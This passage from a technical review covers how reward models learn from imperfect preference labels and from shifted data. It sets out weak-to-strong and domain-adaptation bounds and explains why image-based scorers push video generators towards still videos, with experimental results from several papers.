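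Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, measure the gain by how much the student disagrees with its teacher. For predictions of a number, with $d$ as the average squared difference, they prove that

$$d(\text{student},\text{truth}) \le d(\text{teacher},\text{truth}) - d(\text{student},\text{teacher})$$

If the teacher's error is 0.10 and the student differs from the teacher by 0.04, the student's error is at most 0.06. The student is the closest function to the teacher among those it can represent. If this set of functions is convex (it includes the average of any two of its members) and contains the truth, the lines from the student to the teacher and to the truth form an angle of at least 90 degrees. This bound then follows from Pythagoras' theorem.

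A student's disagreement with its teacher is a sign of improvement only if the student can represent the truth, or come close, because a student too weak for the task also disagrees. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification, which is closer to preference learning. It also relaxes the convexity requirement by considering mixtures of $k$ strong models, which adds an error term that vanishes as $k$ grows.

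In both theories, the student improves by failing to fit the teacher's mistakes. The OpenAI researchers saw the same thing in an experiment with artificial errors. Students recovered well when the errors were unpredictable, but when the errors were easy to imitate, the students learned them and hardly improved on the teacher.

### Why inherited errors are different

Errors in inherited labels are often easy for a reward model to imitate. Suppose that viewers judge 80% of video pairs by appearance and 20% by motion, and that they never disagree. A developer labels all the pairs by appearance, as still images would suggest. In half of the motion pairs, the better-looking video also has better motion. The labels are then right for all of the appearance pairs and half of the motion pairs, or 90% overall.

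A reward model that sees only appearance will score 90% overall and 50% on the motion pairs. Letting it see motion changes nothing, because motion never affects the labels in its training data. Compare this with random flips at the same rate, assuming unlimited data and a model that can represent viewers' real preferences:

| | Random flips | Labels based on appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, all pairs | 90% | 90% |
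| Correct labels, motion pairs | 90% | 50% |
| Reward model's accuracy, all pairs | 100% | 90% |
| Reward model's accuracy, motion pairs | 100% | 50% |

By the earlier calculation, 10% random flips require only 1.6 times as much data. Here more data of the same kind will not help, because $\varepsilon(x)$ is one for a tenth of the pairs and zero for the rest. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (2023) proves a general version of this limit. When label errors can depend on the example, no method can guarantee an error below a level proportional to the amount of noise.

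The 90% also depends on the mix of pairs. If a newer generator makes nearly every video look good, motion might decide 60% of the comparisons, and the same reward model would score only 70%.

The corrected losses don't help either. Robust DPO with $\varepsilon$ set to 10% adds a push towards the recorded winner on every pair, including those where the recorded winner is wrong, so it makes the model more confident in its mistakes. A symmetric loss also leads to the ranking by appearance, since that ranking fits every label. Nor can the student surpass its labels. The gain that Charikar and colleagues guarantee depends on the student disagreeing with its labels, and this student can reproduce them perfectly, so the guaranteed gain is zero. Pseudolabel correction requires mislabelled pairs to have correctly labelled neighbours, but they have few, because similar pairs tend to have similar differences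 in appearance and motion.

Real labels are messier than this, though a student model might still recover part of what they miss. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) works out when students improve on teachers whose labels reflect a misleading association in the data, and proposes a remedy for when they don't. For preference labels, *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) replaces the single flip rate with a probability estimated from the content of each pair. That is more realistic than uniform flipping, but it assumes the underlying judgment is sound and that errors come from disturbances such as distraction or tampering. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) still describes it as an open challenge to learn accurate rewards when label errors depend on the example.

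In the video example, no method can detect the problem from the labels alone, because they would be identical if viewers really did judge every video by appearance. Holding back some of the labels for testing doesn't help, because the reward model would score 100% on them. To find out that motion matters, the developer needs some judgments of the videos themselves or other information about what viewers want.

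## What happens when the outputs to be scored differ from those that were judged?

Distribution shift can make a reward model misjudge new outputs even when all its labels are correct. Theory bounds this error, but the bound includes a quantity that developers can't estimate without new judgments.

### A bound on the error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied classifiers that learn from a source set of examples and then face a different target set. For preferences, the classifier is a rule $h$ that picks the better output in each pair. Apart from a sampling term that shrinks with more data, their bound is

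$$\mathrm{err}_T(h) \le \mathrm{err}_S(h) + \tfrac12\, d(S,T) + \lambda$$

Suppose the source pairs are pairs of photographs and the target pairs are pairs of videos. The source error, $\mathrm{err}_S(h)$, is how often the reward model's preference between two photographs differs from people's. A developer can measure it on photograph pairs held back from training.

The divergence, $d(S,T)$, compares how often two rules disagree on photographs and on videos:

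$$\tfrac12\, d(S,T) = \max_{h,\,h'} \big|\Pr_S[h \ne h'] - \Pr_T[h \ne h']\big|$$

The maximum covers all pairs of rules the model could represent. If two rules agree on every photograph pair but disagree on 30% of video pairs, the photographs give the developer no reason to prefer either rule, and half the divergence is at least 0.30.

The last term, $\lambda$, is the error on photographs plus the error on videos of $h^*$, the best single rule for both sets. It is large when no single rule predicts people's choices well in both.

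The bound comes from combining three steps. The error rate of $h$ on videos is at most that of $h^*$ plus the rate at which the two disagree on videos. That disagreement rate is at most their disagreement rate on photographs plus half the divergence. And they disagree on a photograph only when one of them errs on it.

The earlier video example, in which a rule based on appearance was wrong on 10% of pairs because it missed motion, shows how the terms interact. Suppose now that the developer leaves the labels on photographs, where they are all correct, and that video frames otherwise look like photographs. A reward model that has learned to judge by appearance makes no errors on photographs and still makes 10% on videos. The bound accounts for them differently depending on what the model can represent:

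| Rules the model can represent | Source error | Half the divergence | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance only | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Appearance and motion | 0 | 0.10 or more | 0 |

A model must be able to use motion to score videos well, but even if it can, training on photographs doesn't select a good rule for scoring them.

The bound may be uninformative for large neural networks because they can represent so many rules. If a network can tell photographs from videos, it can represent two rules that agree on every photograph and disagree on every video. Half the divergence is then one, so the bound does not rule out the reward model being wrong on every output it scores.

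### What a developer can estimate

Ben-David and colleagues estimate the divergence without labels by training a classifier to tell source examples from target examples. If the classifier is wrong on a share $e$ of an even mix, the estimate is $2(1-2e)$, which is zero when the classifier can only guess and two when it is always right. They tested this on Amazon reviews, with clothing as the target and other products as sources. Sources with a larger estimated divergence produced higher error on clothing reviews, though for books and DVDs the estimate was too large for the bound to be numerically informative. The estimate can also exaggerate the danger, since a classifier might recognize video frames by compression artefacts that needn't affect anyone's preferences.

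No similar shortcut exists for $\lambda$. In the earlier video example, the same data would fit an audience that cares about motion and one that ignores it, but for a model that sees only appearance, $\lambda$ would be 0.10 for the first audience and zero for the second. Ben-David and colleagues left $\lambda$ out of their calculations because people praise and complain about all products in much the same words. They pointed out that a developer with enough target labels to estimate $\lambda$ accurately wouldn't need the source labels.

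Their theory implies that using old labels can be worse than discarding them. In one illustration, with a linear classifier of about 1,600 features and a distant source, the bound is lowest without the source data once there are about 3,130 target labels, however many source labels are available.

Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, tried to reduce the divergence itself. They gave a language model two outputs. One scores answers, and the other, a critic, classifies them as source or target from the model's internal representation. Training adjusts the representation to make the critic fail while fitting the scores to the source labels. The method needs target answers but no judgments of them. Its guarantee has no $\lambda$ because it assumes one true reward governs both kinds of answer.

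In one test, the source was Reddit answers that a language model had rewritten in formal English, and the target was the original posts, with their slang and errors. Average accuracy on the target rose from 67% to 70%, compared with about 73% for a model trained on target labels. In another test, the source was short fragments of arguments and the target was full student essays. The correlation with human essay scores rose only from 0.52 to 0.58, while training on target labels gave 0.86 and simpler forms of regularization reached 0.57. One plausible reason is that an essay has qualities, such as organization, that a fragment can't show.

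Making the two kinds of output look alike can also remove information needed to score them. In the video example, a representation that discarded motion would reduce the divergence to zero but raise $\lambda$ from zero to 0.10, and the reward model would make the same mistakes as before.

### When the data never vary a feature

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, asked when a fixed set of comparisons is enough to train a good policy. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. For video, these might be sharpness $s$ and flicker $f$:

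$$r = w_s\, s + w_f\, f$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a pair that differs by $\Delta s$ in sharpness and $\Delta f$ in flicker adds this to the loss:

$$-\log \sigma\big(w_s\,\Delta s + w_f\,\Delta f\big)$$

Photographs don't flicker, so $\Delta f$ is zero for every pair and $w_f$ drops out. The model fits the labels equally well whether it rewards flicker, punishes it or ignores it. A million more photograph pairs would make the estimate of $w_s$ more precise but leave $w_f$ as uncertain as before. Giving more weight to the photograph pairs that most resemble videos doesn't help either, since none of them differ in flicker.

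A few comparisons may not be enough either. Zhu and colleagues prove this with four abstract outputs, which the table presents as video clips. Sharpness adds 0.1 points and flicker subtracts one point.

| Clip | Sharp | Flickers | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | −0.9 |
| B | no | yes | −1.0 |
| C | no | no | 0 |
| D | yes | no | 0.1 |

Raters compare A with B many times, which teaches the model about sharpness, but compare B with C only once. Under Bradley–Terry, they prefer the flickering clip B in that one comparison with probability $\sigma(-1)$, or 27%, no matter how many times they compare A with B. If they prefer B, the model learns that flicker is good. A policy that picks the highest-scoring clip then chooses A or B, both of which are at least one point worse than D.

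A cautious version of the method succeeds on the same data by subtracting a penalty from the score wherever the comparisons leave it uncertain. Clips C and D differ only in sharpness, which the data cover well, so D still scores higher than C after the penalty. The scores of clips A and B depend on the weight for flicker, which the data leave uncertain, so the penalty lowers them too far for either clip to be chosen. The policy's shortfall then shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons.

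The general condition is that the following number must not be too large:

$$\big\lVert \Sigma^{-1/2}\,(\bar\phi - v)\big\rVert, \qquad \Sigma = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Delta\phi_i\,\Delta\phi_i^{\top}$$

Here $\Delta\phi_i$ is the difference between the feature vectors of the two outputs in pair $i$, $\bar\phi$ is the average feature vector of the best policy's outputs, and $v$ is the feature vector of a reference output. If the judged pairs rarely differ in some feature, $\Sigma$ is small in that direction and its inverse is large, so the number is large if the best policy's outputs differ from the reference in that feature. If the number doubles, the same guarantee needs four times as many comparisons.

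This condition, called coverage, concerns only the outputs of a good policy, so the data needn't include every kind of output. But a cautious policy avoids unfamiliar features, so it would avoid graceful camera movement as readily as flicker. Zhu and colleagues see the KL penalty as a practical form of caution, though it has the limitation noted earlier when a video generator's reward comes from photographs. Their guarantees are for linear rewards, and their bound for nonlinear rewards includes an error that remains even with unlimited data.

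### Separating the cost of shift from the cost of weak labels

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, measured how much accuracy text reward models lose on an unseen dataset. They used three datasets about helpfulness (HelpSteer3, UltraFeedback and Anthropic Helpful) and three about harmlessness (Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL).

The experiment followed the weak-to-strong design. The researchers split each training set in half. The teacher, with 1 to 2 billion parameters, learned from the original, or "gold", labels on one half and then labelled the other half. The student, with 8 billion parameters, learned from those weak labels. The researchers then tested the student on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on pairs from the other two datasets in its category, neither of which it had trained on. With two model families, Llama and Qwen, this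 produced 24 transfers to unseen datasets.

For each transfer, the student's accuracy falls short of a strong model trained on gold labels from the target dataset itself. To divide this gap, Le and colleagues introduced a third model, equally strong, trained on gold labels from the source dataset. Let $A$ be accuracy on the target dataset:

$$A_{\text{target gold}} - A_{\text{student}} = \underbrace{\big(A_{\text{target gold}} - A_{\text{source gold}}\big)}_{\text{shift}} + \underbrace{\big(A_{\text{source gold}} - A_{\text{student}}\big)}_{\text{weak labels}}$$

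A Llama model trained on Anthropic Helpful's gold labels scored 72.6% on that dataset. One trained on HelpSteer3's gold labels scored 61.0% there, and a student trained on weak HelpSteer3 labels scored 54.4%. Of the 18.2-point gap between the first and last scores, 11.7 points came from the change of dataset and 6.6 from the weak labels.

The table shows averages over the 24 transfers, in percentage points. The last column shows the gap on the student's training dataset.

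| Training method | Gap on unseen datasets | Due to shift | Due to weak labels | Gap on own dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training on weak labels | 6.37 | 5.22 | 1.15 | 1.01 |
| Extra reward for confident predictions | 6.27 | 5.22 | 1.05 | 1.56 |
| SEAM | 8.05 | 5.22 | 2.83 | 8.73 |
| Representation anchoring | 5.45 | 5.22 | 0.23 | −0.11 |

In SEAM, an existing method, the strong model writes reasons based on general principles and the weak model then chooses the label. Although SEAM's loss from labels is larger, shift still accounts for most of the gap. Plain students did better than models trained on gold source labels in 9 of the 24 transfers.

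The average loss of 5.22 points varies widely between datasets and objectives. The accuracies for individual datasets imply an average loss from shift of 8.4 points for helpfulness and 2.0 for harmlessness. The harmlessness figure is low because models trained on either of the other two datasets did better on PKU-SafeRLHF than models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself. With Llama, training on RAIL's gold labels gave 96.5% accuracy on PKU-SafeRLHF, while training on PKU-SafeRLHF's own gold labels gave 89.3%, though RAIL has less than a third as many training pairs. Accuracy with PKU-SafeRLHF's own labels was therefore not the ceiling it was supposed to be. Without the four transfers to PKU-SafeRLHF, the average loss is 7.4 points. Models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF lost about 9 points on the other two datasets.

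The weak teachers were on average only 2.2 points less accurate on their own datasets than strong models trained on gold labels, so the students learned from fairly good labels. Copying readers' preferences onto recordings could introduce far more errors. These results therefore don't show that label errors generally do little harm.

The 5.22-point drop under distribution shift also combines the effects of several differences between the datasets, as Le and colleagues acknowledge. Preferred answers average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. People judged the answers in HelpSteer3, while GPT-4 judged those in UltraFeedback. PKU-SafeRLHF's labels favor the safer answer, while RAIL's are based on several criteria for responsible AI. In the bound, unfamiliar prompts and answers contribute to the divergence, and conflicting standards contribute to $\lambda$. The drop includes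 both, so it would be smaller if the annotators of every dataset had applied the same standard.

### Keeping the pretrained representation

Representation anchoring, the method that Le and colleagues propose, rests on the idea that a pretrained model already represents much of what matters for judging answers, and that training on one dataset can distort this. They keep a frozen copy of the model and add a penalty to the loss for moving away from it:

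$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{preference}} + c\,\frac{1}{km}\sum_{t=1}^{k}\big\lVert s_t - s_t^{\text{frozen}}\big\rVert^2$$

Here $s_t$ is the list of $m$ numbers that represents token $t$ of a $k$-token answer in the model's final layer. The penalty applies to both answers in a pair. Training takes about 14% longer, and the developer discards the frozen copy afterwards.

Anchoring helped most where plain training did badly. For Llama trained on HelpSteer3, it raised accuracy on Anthropic Helpful from 54.4% to 61.2% and on HelpSteer3 itself from 75.7% to 77.6%. Stopping training early or limiting the number of trainable parameters gave smaller gains. Penalizing changes to the model's parameters instead of its representation worked better on UltraFeedback but worse on Anthropic Helpful. When the Llama reward models trained on HelpSteer3 were used to choose among four UltraFeedback answers,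 the anchored model picked the best answer 48.9% of the time and the plainly trained model 45.2%.

The smallest of the three penalty strengths tested, $c = 0.0001$, worked best, so an even weaker one might do better. Anchoring was worse than plain training in 7 of the 24 transfers. The clearest failure was with Qwen trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic Helpful, where the anchored model scored 56.8%, below the weak teacher's 59.4%. Changing the penalty's strength or the anchored layer didn't fix this.

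Better labels from HelpSteer3 wouldn't have helped either, because the strong model trained on its gold labels scored only 58.4% on Anthropic Helpful. SEAM, whose labels are based on general principles, reached 67.6%, though its accuracy on HelpSteer3 fell to 64.2%. These results suggest that the two datasets' standards conflict, which no regularizer can resolve.

### Explicit and implicit rewards

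The form of the reward also affects how well it transfers. A separate reward model gives an explicit score, while a policy trained with DPO has an implicit one, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which a developer can use to rank new answers.

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compared explicit and implicit rewards using models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, explicit rewards were more accurate in 52% of experiments, about what one would expect by chance. On other datasets, they were more accurate in 95%. Under shift, the implicit reward was less accurate by 3% on average and by 7% at most. It did worse both when only the prompts changed and when only the answers did. The researchers then used each reward to label new answers for two further rounds of DPO. The resulting policies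 beat GPT-4's answers 13.9% of the time with the explicit reward and 11.1% with the implicit one.

In a newer test, the result depended on the kind of shift. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both forms from the same six language models, first on UltraFeedback and then on a set of math answers. The table shows average preference accuracy.

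| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | held-out pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | the same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | math and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Math | held-out pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Math | a different set of math answers | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Math | chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Explicit rewards did much better than implicit rewards when the wording changed but the subject stayed the same. An explicit reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole answer. Paraphrases tend to have similar representations, so training that raises the score of one usually raises the score of the other. The implicit reward depends on the probabilities of particular tokens. Raising the probability of "yes" at some point in an answer lowers the probability of "certainly"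 there, so a paraphrase of the preferred answer can lose reward.

Razin and colleagues trained models to prefer four ways of agreeing with a statement to four ways of disagreeing. Explicit and implicit rewards both ranked these answers perfectly. On paraphrases of the same answers, explicit rewards were still right every time, but implicit rewards were right only about 2% of the time because training had led them to favor the wrong paraphrase.

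The researchers also tested a rival explanation, that implicit rewards do worse because the model has to learn to write good answers as well as recognize them. They used the puzzle of finding a closed route through every point of a network, where checking a solution is much easier than finding one. The implicit reward identified correct routes 99% of the time, even though the model couldn't produce any.

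The paper does not settle why implicit rewards transferred better than separate reward models from UltraFeedback to math and code. From math to chat and code, both did little better than guessing. When translated or reworded answers inherit labels, the evidence favours training a separate reward model, but doing so made almost no difference when the math labels were used for chat.

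## Can judgments of still images reward video?

Judgments of still images help to choose between videos because people dislike ugly video frames as well as ugly photographs. But still images contain no movement, and a video generator trained only to raise its ratings from an image scorer tends to make videos in which little moves. In 2025 and 2026, developers kept using image scorers and added separate rewards for motion.

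### Scoring a video frame by frame

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) wanted to train a video generator on human preferences, but they had no reward model for video and considered it too expensive to collect the comparisons for one. In *InstructVideo*, they argued that videos are natural extensions of images, so preferences about images should also apply to videos. They used HPSv2, a predecessor of HPSv3, as their reward model. It had been trained on 430,000 pairs of images.

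Their generator made videos of 16 frames. When they scored the frames densely, motion became less continuous, so they divided each video into $S = 4$ segments, drew one random frame from each, and averaged the scores:

$$R = \frac1S\sum_{i=1}^{S} s\big(x_{g(i)}, c\big)$$

Here $x_{g(i)}$ is the frame drawn from segment $i$, $c$ is the caption and $s$ is the HPSv2 score. This reward produced videos with twitching shapes and jittering colors. Yuan and colleagues blamed the equal weights, which push all frames towards equally high scores even though scores naturally vary over the course of a video. They therefore multiplied each score by a weight that falls with distance from the middle of the video:

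$$f_i = e^{-|g(i) - 8|}$$

The central frame has a weight of 1, its neighbors 0.37, and frames four places away 0.02. On average, the middle eight frames carry about 98% of the total weight, so the first four and last four frames barely affect the reward.

The researchers report that human annotators preferred the new videos, which had clearer structure and better color while their motion stayed fluid. However, the researchers tracked training progress with HPSv2 scores of single frames, which can't reveal a loss of motion.

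*Video Diffusion Alignment via Reward Gradients* (Prabhudesai, Mendonca and colleagues, 2024) applied the same idea to several generators with a method called VADER. It adds up frame scores from HPSv2 or from PickScore, another image scorer. Like InstructVideo, it uses reward gradients, calculating how each pixel would have to change to raise the score and passing this information back to the generator. Methods without gradients learn from a single number for the whole video.

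Prabhudesai and colleagues recognized that their objective could make all frames identical or leave them incoherent. They saw neither problem, which they credit to the generator's original training. Another possible reason is that both projects passed the gradient through only the last denoising step. According to Yuan and colleagues, early steps set a video's coarse structure and later steps refine it, so training may have changed textures more readily than movement.

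### Why averaging frame scores favors still videos

Suppose a video $v$ consists of frames $x_1, \dots, x_F$, and its reward is the average score:

$$R(v) = \frac1F\sum_{i=1}^{F} s(x_i)$$

Drawing a random frame from each segment gives this same reward on average, since every frame is equally likely to be drawn.

A reward that sums the scores of individual frames doesn't depend on their order. A clip of a cup falling off a table gets the same reward if it is played backwards or if its frames are shuffled, even though the shuffled clip would flicker violently.

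Now let $x^*$ be the frame with the highest score. No average can exceed its largest term, so

$$R(v) = \frac1F\sum_{i=1}^{F} s(x_i) \;\le\; s(x^*) = R(x^*, x^*, \dots, x^*)$$

Repeating the best frame therefore scores at least as high as the original video. If four frames score 6, 9, 8 and 7, the video earns their average, 7.5, while a video that repeats the second frame earns 9. The gain is the best score minus the average, so it is zero only when all the frames score the same. It should be small for a slow pan across a landscape and large for a dancer, whose movements cause blur and awkward poses.

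Unequal weights don't remove this incentive. For any fixed weights $w_i \ge 0$,

$$\sum_i w_i\, s(x_i) \;\le\; \Big(\sum_i w_i\Big)\, s(x^*)$$

and the right-hand side is again the reward of the still video. Yuan and colleagues' weights make the order of frames matter, but only because the best frame earns most in the middle. Averaging the top 30% of frames, as the LongCat-Video developers do in one of their two image rewards, weakens the incentive without removing it. If ten frames score from 1 to 10, freezing the best one gains 4.5 points under a plain average and 1 point under the top-30% rule.

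These inequalities compare rewards and don't predict what a generator will learn. Suppose a still video's reward is half a point higher than a moving one's. By the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, training with $\beta = 0.1$ multiplies the odds of the still video relative to the moving one by about 150. If the starting generator was a million times as likely to make the moving video, that video remains thousands of times as likely. With $\beta = 0.03$, the still video becomes the likelier of the two. This is consistent with Prabhudesai and colleagues' explanation, but it also means that the starting generator's tendency to make moving videos no longer protects against still ones if the penalty is weak enough. Any reduction in movement that improves the average frame also earns a higher reward, even if the video doesn't freeze completely.

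*Free²Guide* (Kim, Kim and Ye, 2024) also criticizes summed frame scores for giving no guidance on how a video changes over time. It instead arranges numbered frames in a grid and shows them as one picture to a vision-language model, which answers questions about images. The prompt explains the order of the frames, and the model gives a score from 1 to 9. Because the model scores the sequence as a whole, the inequality no longer applies. The model could in principle give a shuffled or frozen video a lower score, though it still has to infer movement from a few stills.

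### Can image scorers predict which video people prefer?

An image scorer can be a poor training target and still be useful for comparing two ordinary videos, because both videos move and they often differ in how good they look. In *VisionReward*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested this with four image scorers and two reward models trained on video, including their own model, VisionReward. To train it, they had annotators answer 64 yes-or-no questions about videos, covering qualities such as stability and physics. The researchers then used 1,795 pairs of videos to work out how much each answer should count towards the total score.

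The table shows preference accuracy on pairs for which people had a preference.

| Reward model | Learned from | GenAI-Bench (clips within 2 seconds) | MonetBench (6-second clips) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | images | 72.1% | 58.4% |
| PickScore | images | 75.4% | 61.6% |
| HPSv2 | images | 73.0% | 62.5% |
| MPS | images | 67.6% | 58.9% |
| VideoScore | videos | 71.4% | 54.9% |
| VisionReward | videos | 74.4% | 72.1% |

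On the short clips, PickScore was slightly more accurate than VisionReward. On the longer ones, VisionReward led PickScore by 10.5 points and led HPSv2, the best image scorer on those clips, by 9.6. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to the dynamic information in longer videos. This is plausible because less can happen in two seconds, and a scorer that rates only appearance cannot judge pairs where the preference depends on motion.

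But the two tests differ in more than clip length. Xu and colleagues built both MonetBench and VisionReward, and MonetBench's videos came from the same three generators as most of VisionReward's training videos. Some of VisionReward's lead may therefore come from having trained on those generators' output. VideoScore also trained on videos, yet it did worse than every image scorer on the longer clips, so training on video isn't enough to beat image scorers. A cleaner test would cut the same six-second videos to two seconds and collect new judgments of both versions.

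In *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation*, Wang, Zang and colleagues (2025) make a more direct comparison by training the same vision-language model on different kinds of judgment. One version learned from about 69,000 examples of judged images and another from about 67,000 of judged videos. Two more learned from judgments of written answers to questions about images or videos. They then tested each version on generated videos and images.

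| Trained on judgments of | Accuracy on generated videos | Accuracy on generated images |
|---|---|---|
| nothing further | 50.2% | 53.2% |
| generated images | 55.2% | 64.0% |
| generated videos | 62.4% | 60.2% |
| answers about images | 52.5% | 61.8% |
| answers about videos | 57.8% | 57.5% |

The paper labels the video test as GenAI-Bench, but these figures match its results on another set, VideoGen-RewardBench.

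Training on image judgments raised accuracy on videos by 5.0 points, about 41% of the gain from a similar number of video judgments. Transfer from videos to images was better, with video judgments giving about 65% of the gain that image judgments gave on images, perhaps because judging a video partly involves judging its frames. Judgments of written answers about videos helped more with generated videos than judgments of generated images did. Checking these answers requires the model to follow what happens in the video, which may matter more here than practice at judging images.

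### Training on images and videos together

A developer who has some video judgments can supplement them with image judgments. Wang, Zang and colleagues did this with UnifiedReward, which they trained on about 236,000 examples from existing datasets. They added the different kinds of judgment in stages and tested the results on two sets of video pairs.

| Training data | GenAI-Bench | VideoGen-RewardBench |
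|---|---|---|
| Generated videos | 69.4% | 62.4% |
| Generated videos and images | 73.6% | 70.7% |
| The same, plus answers about images and videos | 77.2% | 79.3% |

To check whether longer training explained the gains, the researchers trained the video-only version for as many steps as the full model by repeating its data. Accuracy on VideoGen-RewardBench rose only from 62.4% to 63.1%, which rules out extra training steps as the main cause. But this doesn't show that images are better than more videos, because the control added no new videos. An equal number of newly judged videos might have helped more than the images did.

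The mix of examples also affects accuracy. With 10,000 examples of each of the four kinds, accuracy on the GenAI-Bench videos was 71.5%. Tripling everything except the judgments of generated videos lowered it to 69.8%, and tripling those as well raised it to 72.9%. The differences are small, but they suggest that a large number of image labels can reduce the benefit of a small number of video labels.

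Later models in the same line also judge both images and videos. *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a version that writes out long reasoning before giving a judgment. In *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation*, Wang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained a version that adapts its criteria to the prompt. It starts with three standard criteria and can add others, such as the dynamics and physics of an action when a video contains a lot of movement and contact. The researchers report improvements from using it to train the image generator FLUX and the video generators Wan2.1 and Wan2.2. Since these models process a video as a whole, the inequality for averaged frames doesn't apply to them, though they may favor still videos for other reasons.

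### Adding a reward for motion

The *LongCat-Video Technical Report* uses a motion reward that offsets the loss of movement under HPSv3 alone. The developers started from VideoAlign, a reward model trained on human comparisons of videos, and trained it further on their own annotated videos. The motion model tended to prefer certain colors, so they converted its videos to grayscale for both training and scoring. A separate model used the color videos to judge how well each one matched its caption.

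For each prompt, the developers generate a group of videos and compare each one with the group's average. They divide the difference by the largest standard deviation found in any group and add up the results for the different rewards:

$$A = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{R_k - \mu_k}{\sigma_{\max,k}}$$

Here $R_k$ is the video's score on reward $k$, $\mu_k$ is the group's average score on it, and $w_k$ is the reward's weight. Suppose two rewards have equal weights, and freezing a video raises its image score by one standard deviation but lowers its motion score by one. The total doesn't change, so freezing isn't rewarded. If the image reward has twice the weight, freezing raises the total.

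Pu and Kong (2026), in *NoisEasier*, built a motion reward without any human judgments. It uses optical flow, an estimate of how far each part of the picture moves between two frames. Let $a$ be the average amount of movement after subtracting the movement of the frame as a whole, and $b$ the average change in movement from one moment to the next. The reward is

$$R_{\text{motion}} = \tanh(a) + \lambda\big(1-\tanh(b)\big)$$

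The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1. A still video has $a = b = 0$ and scores $\lambda$. A video whose subject moves strongly but steadily scores nearly $1+\lambda$. A violently jittering video scores about 1, which is higher than a still video if $\lambda$ is below one. A steady sideways pan across a flat scene scores no higher than a still video, because subtracting the overall movement removes the pan's motion.

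The researchers tested this reward and several others separately. They left the generator's parameters alone and adjusted the random noise from which it makes each video, following the reward's gradient for 25 steps. They measured movement with dynamic degree, a metric from the public video benchmark VBench that gives roughly the percentage of videos with substantial motion.

*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used the same measure while training the parameters of a small version of Wan2.1. The table combines the two experiments, which started from different generators.

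| Experiment | Reward | Dynamic degree |
|---|---|---|
| Pu and Kong | none | 70.8 |
| | HPSv2 (images) | 54.7 |
| | ImageReward (images) | 61.1 |
| | ViCLIP (match between video and text) | 63.9 |
| | motion | 85.6 |
| | all four | 71.4 |
| Choi and colleagues | none | 54.2 |
| | VideoAlign (videos) | 2.8 |
| | VideoAlign, with HPSv3 for visual quality | 5.6 |
| | the same, plus motion | 75.0 |

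In Pu and Kong's experiment, both image rewards reduced movement. The motion reward increased it but made videos match their prompts less closely. For example, the score for showing several requested objects together fell from 54.5 to 47.7. Combining all the rewards raised that score to 76.6 and kept movement near its starting level. Fine-tuning the generator's parameters on the same mix also preserved movement, with a dynamic degree of 74.7, so the benefit wasn't limited to adjusting the noise.

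Dynamic degree and the motion rewards in both experiments rely on optical flow. The high scores therefore show that the generators learned to produce more motion, but give little evidence that people would find the motion natural.

### Stillness without an image reward

The largest loss of movement in the table came from VideoAlign, which learned from videos. It scores visual quality, motion quality and fit to the prompt separately, a design Li and colleagues call VideoReward. Movement nearly disappeared even though one of the three scores was for motion, possibly because motion quality concerns whether movement looks right, and a still video has no movement that could look wrong. The training runs also had no penalty for moving away from the starting generator.

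This result is hard to reconcile with LongCat-Video's, where a motion reward built on VideoAlign counteracted the stillness caused by HPSv3. LongCat-Video had trained its motion reward further on its own data, removed color, and included a KL penalty. Any of these changes could explain the difference.

A generator's overall score can rise even as its videos lose motion. When Choi and colleagues used HPSv3 to reward visual quality, the overall VBench score rose from the starting generator's 76.0 to 80.4, while dynamic degree, which measures motion, fell from 54.2 to 5.6. Dynamic degree is only one of seven measures in VBench's quality score, so gains in the others can outweigh a drop in it.

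Adding a motion reward doesn't guarantee more movement either. Choi and colleagues used three methods to train a different generator, which animates a given image. All three used the same mix of rewards, including one for motion. Dynamic degree rose from 64.6 to 72.4 with their own method but fell to 47.6 and 51.2 with the other two.

VisionReward also reduced movement when Xu and colleagues used it to choose pairs for DPO. Its own score for dynamics fell from 0.053 to 0.034, while its overall score rose from 4.30 to 4.52. They then kept only pairs in which the winner was at least as good as the loser on every dimension, so a sharper video could no longer win if it moved less. With the same number of pairs, the dynamics score fell only to 0.042 and the overall score rose to 4.57.

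Training with a reward can reduce movement in generated videos even when the reward contains no human preferences. In *CoRe* (2026), a reward model learned to tell real videos from generated ones, and the generator was trained towards a target score of 0.9. Dynamic degree, a measure of movement, fell from 68.1 to 56.9. The reward model gave both real and generated videos about 0.55, so the generator never reached the target and training kept pushing it towards higher scores. When the researchers instead rewarded the generator for closing the gap between its videos and real ones, dynamic degree was 69.4.

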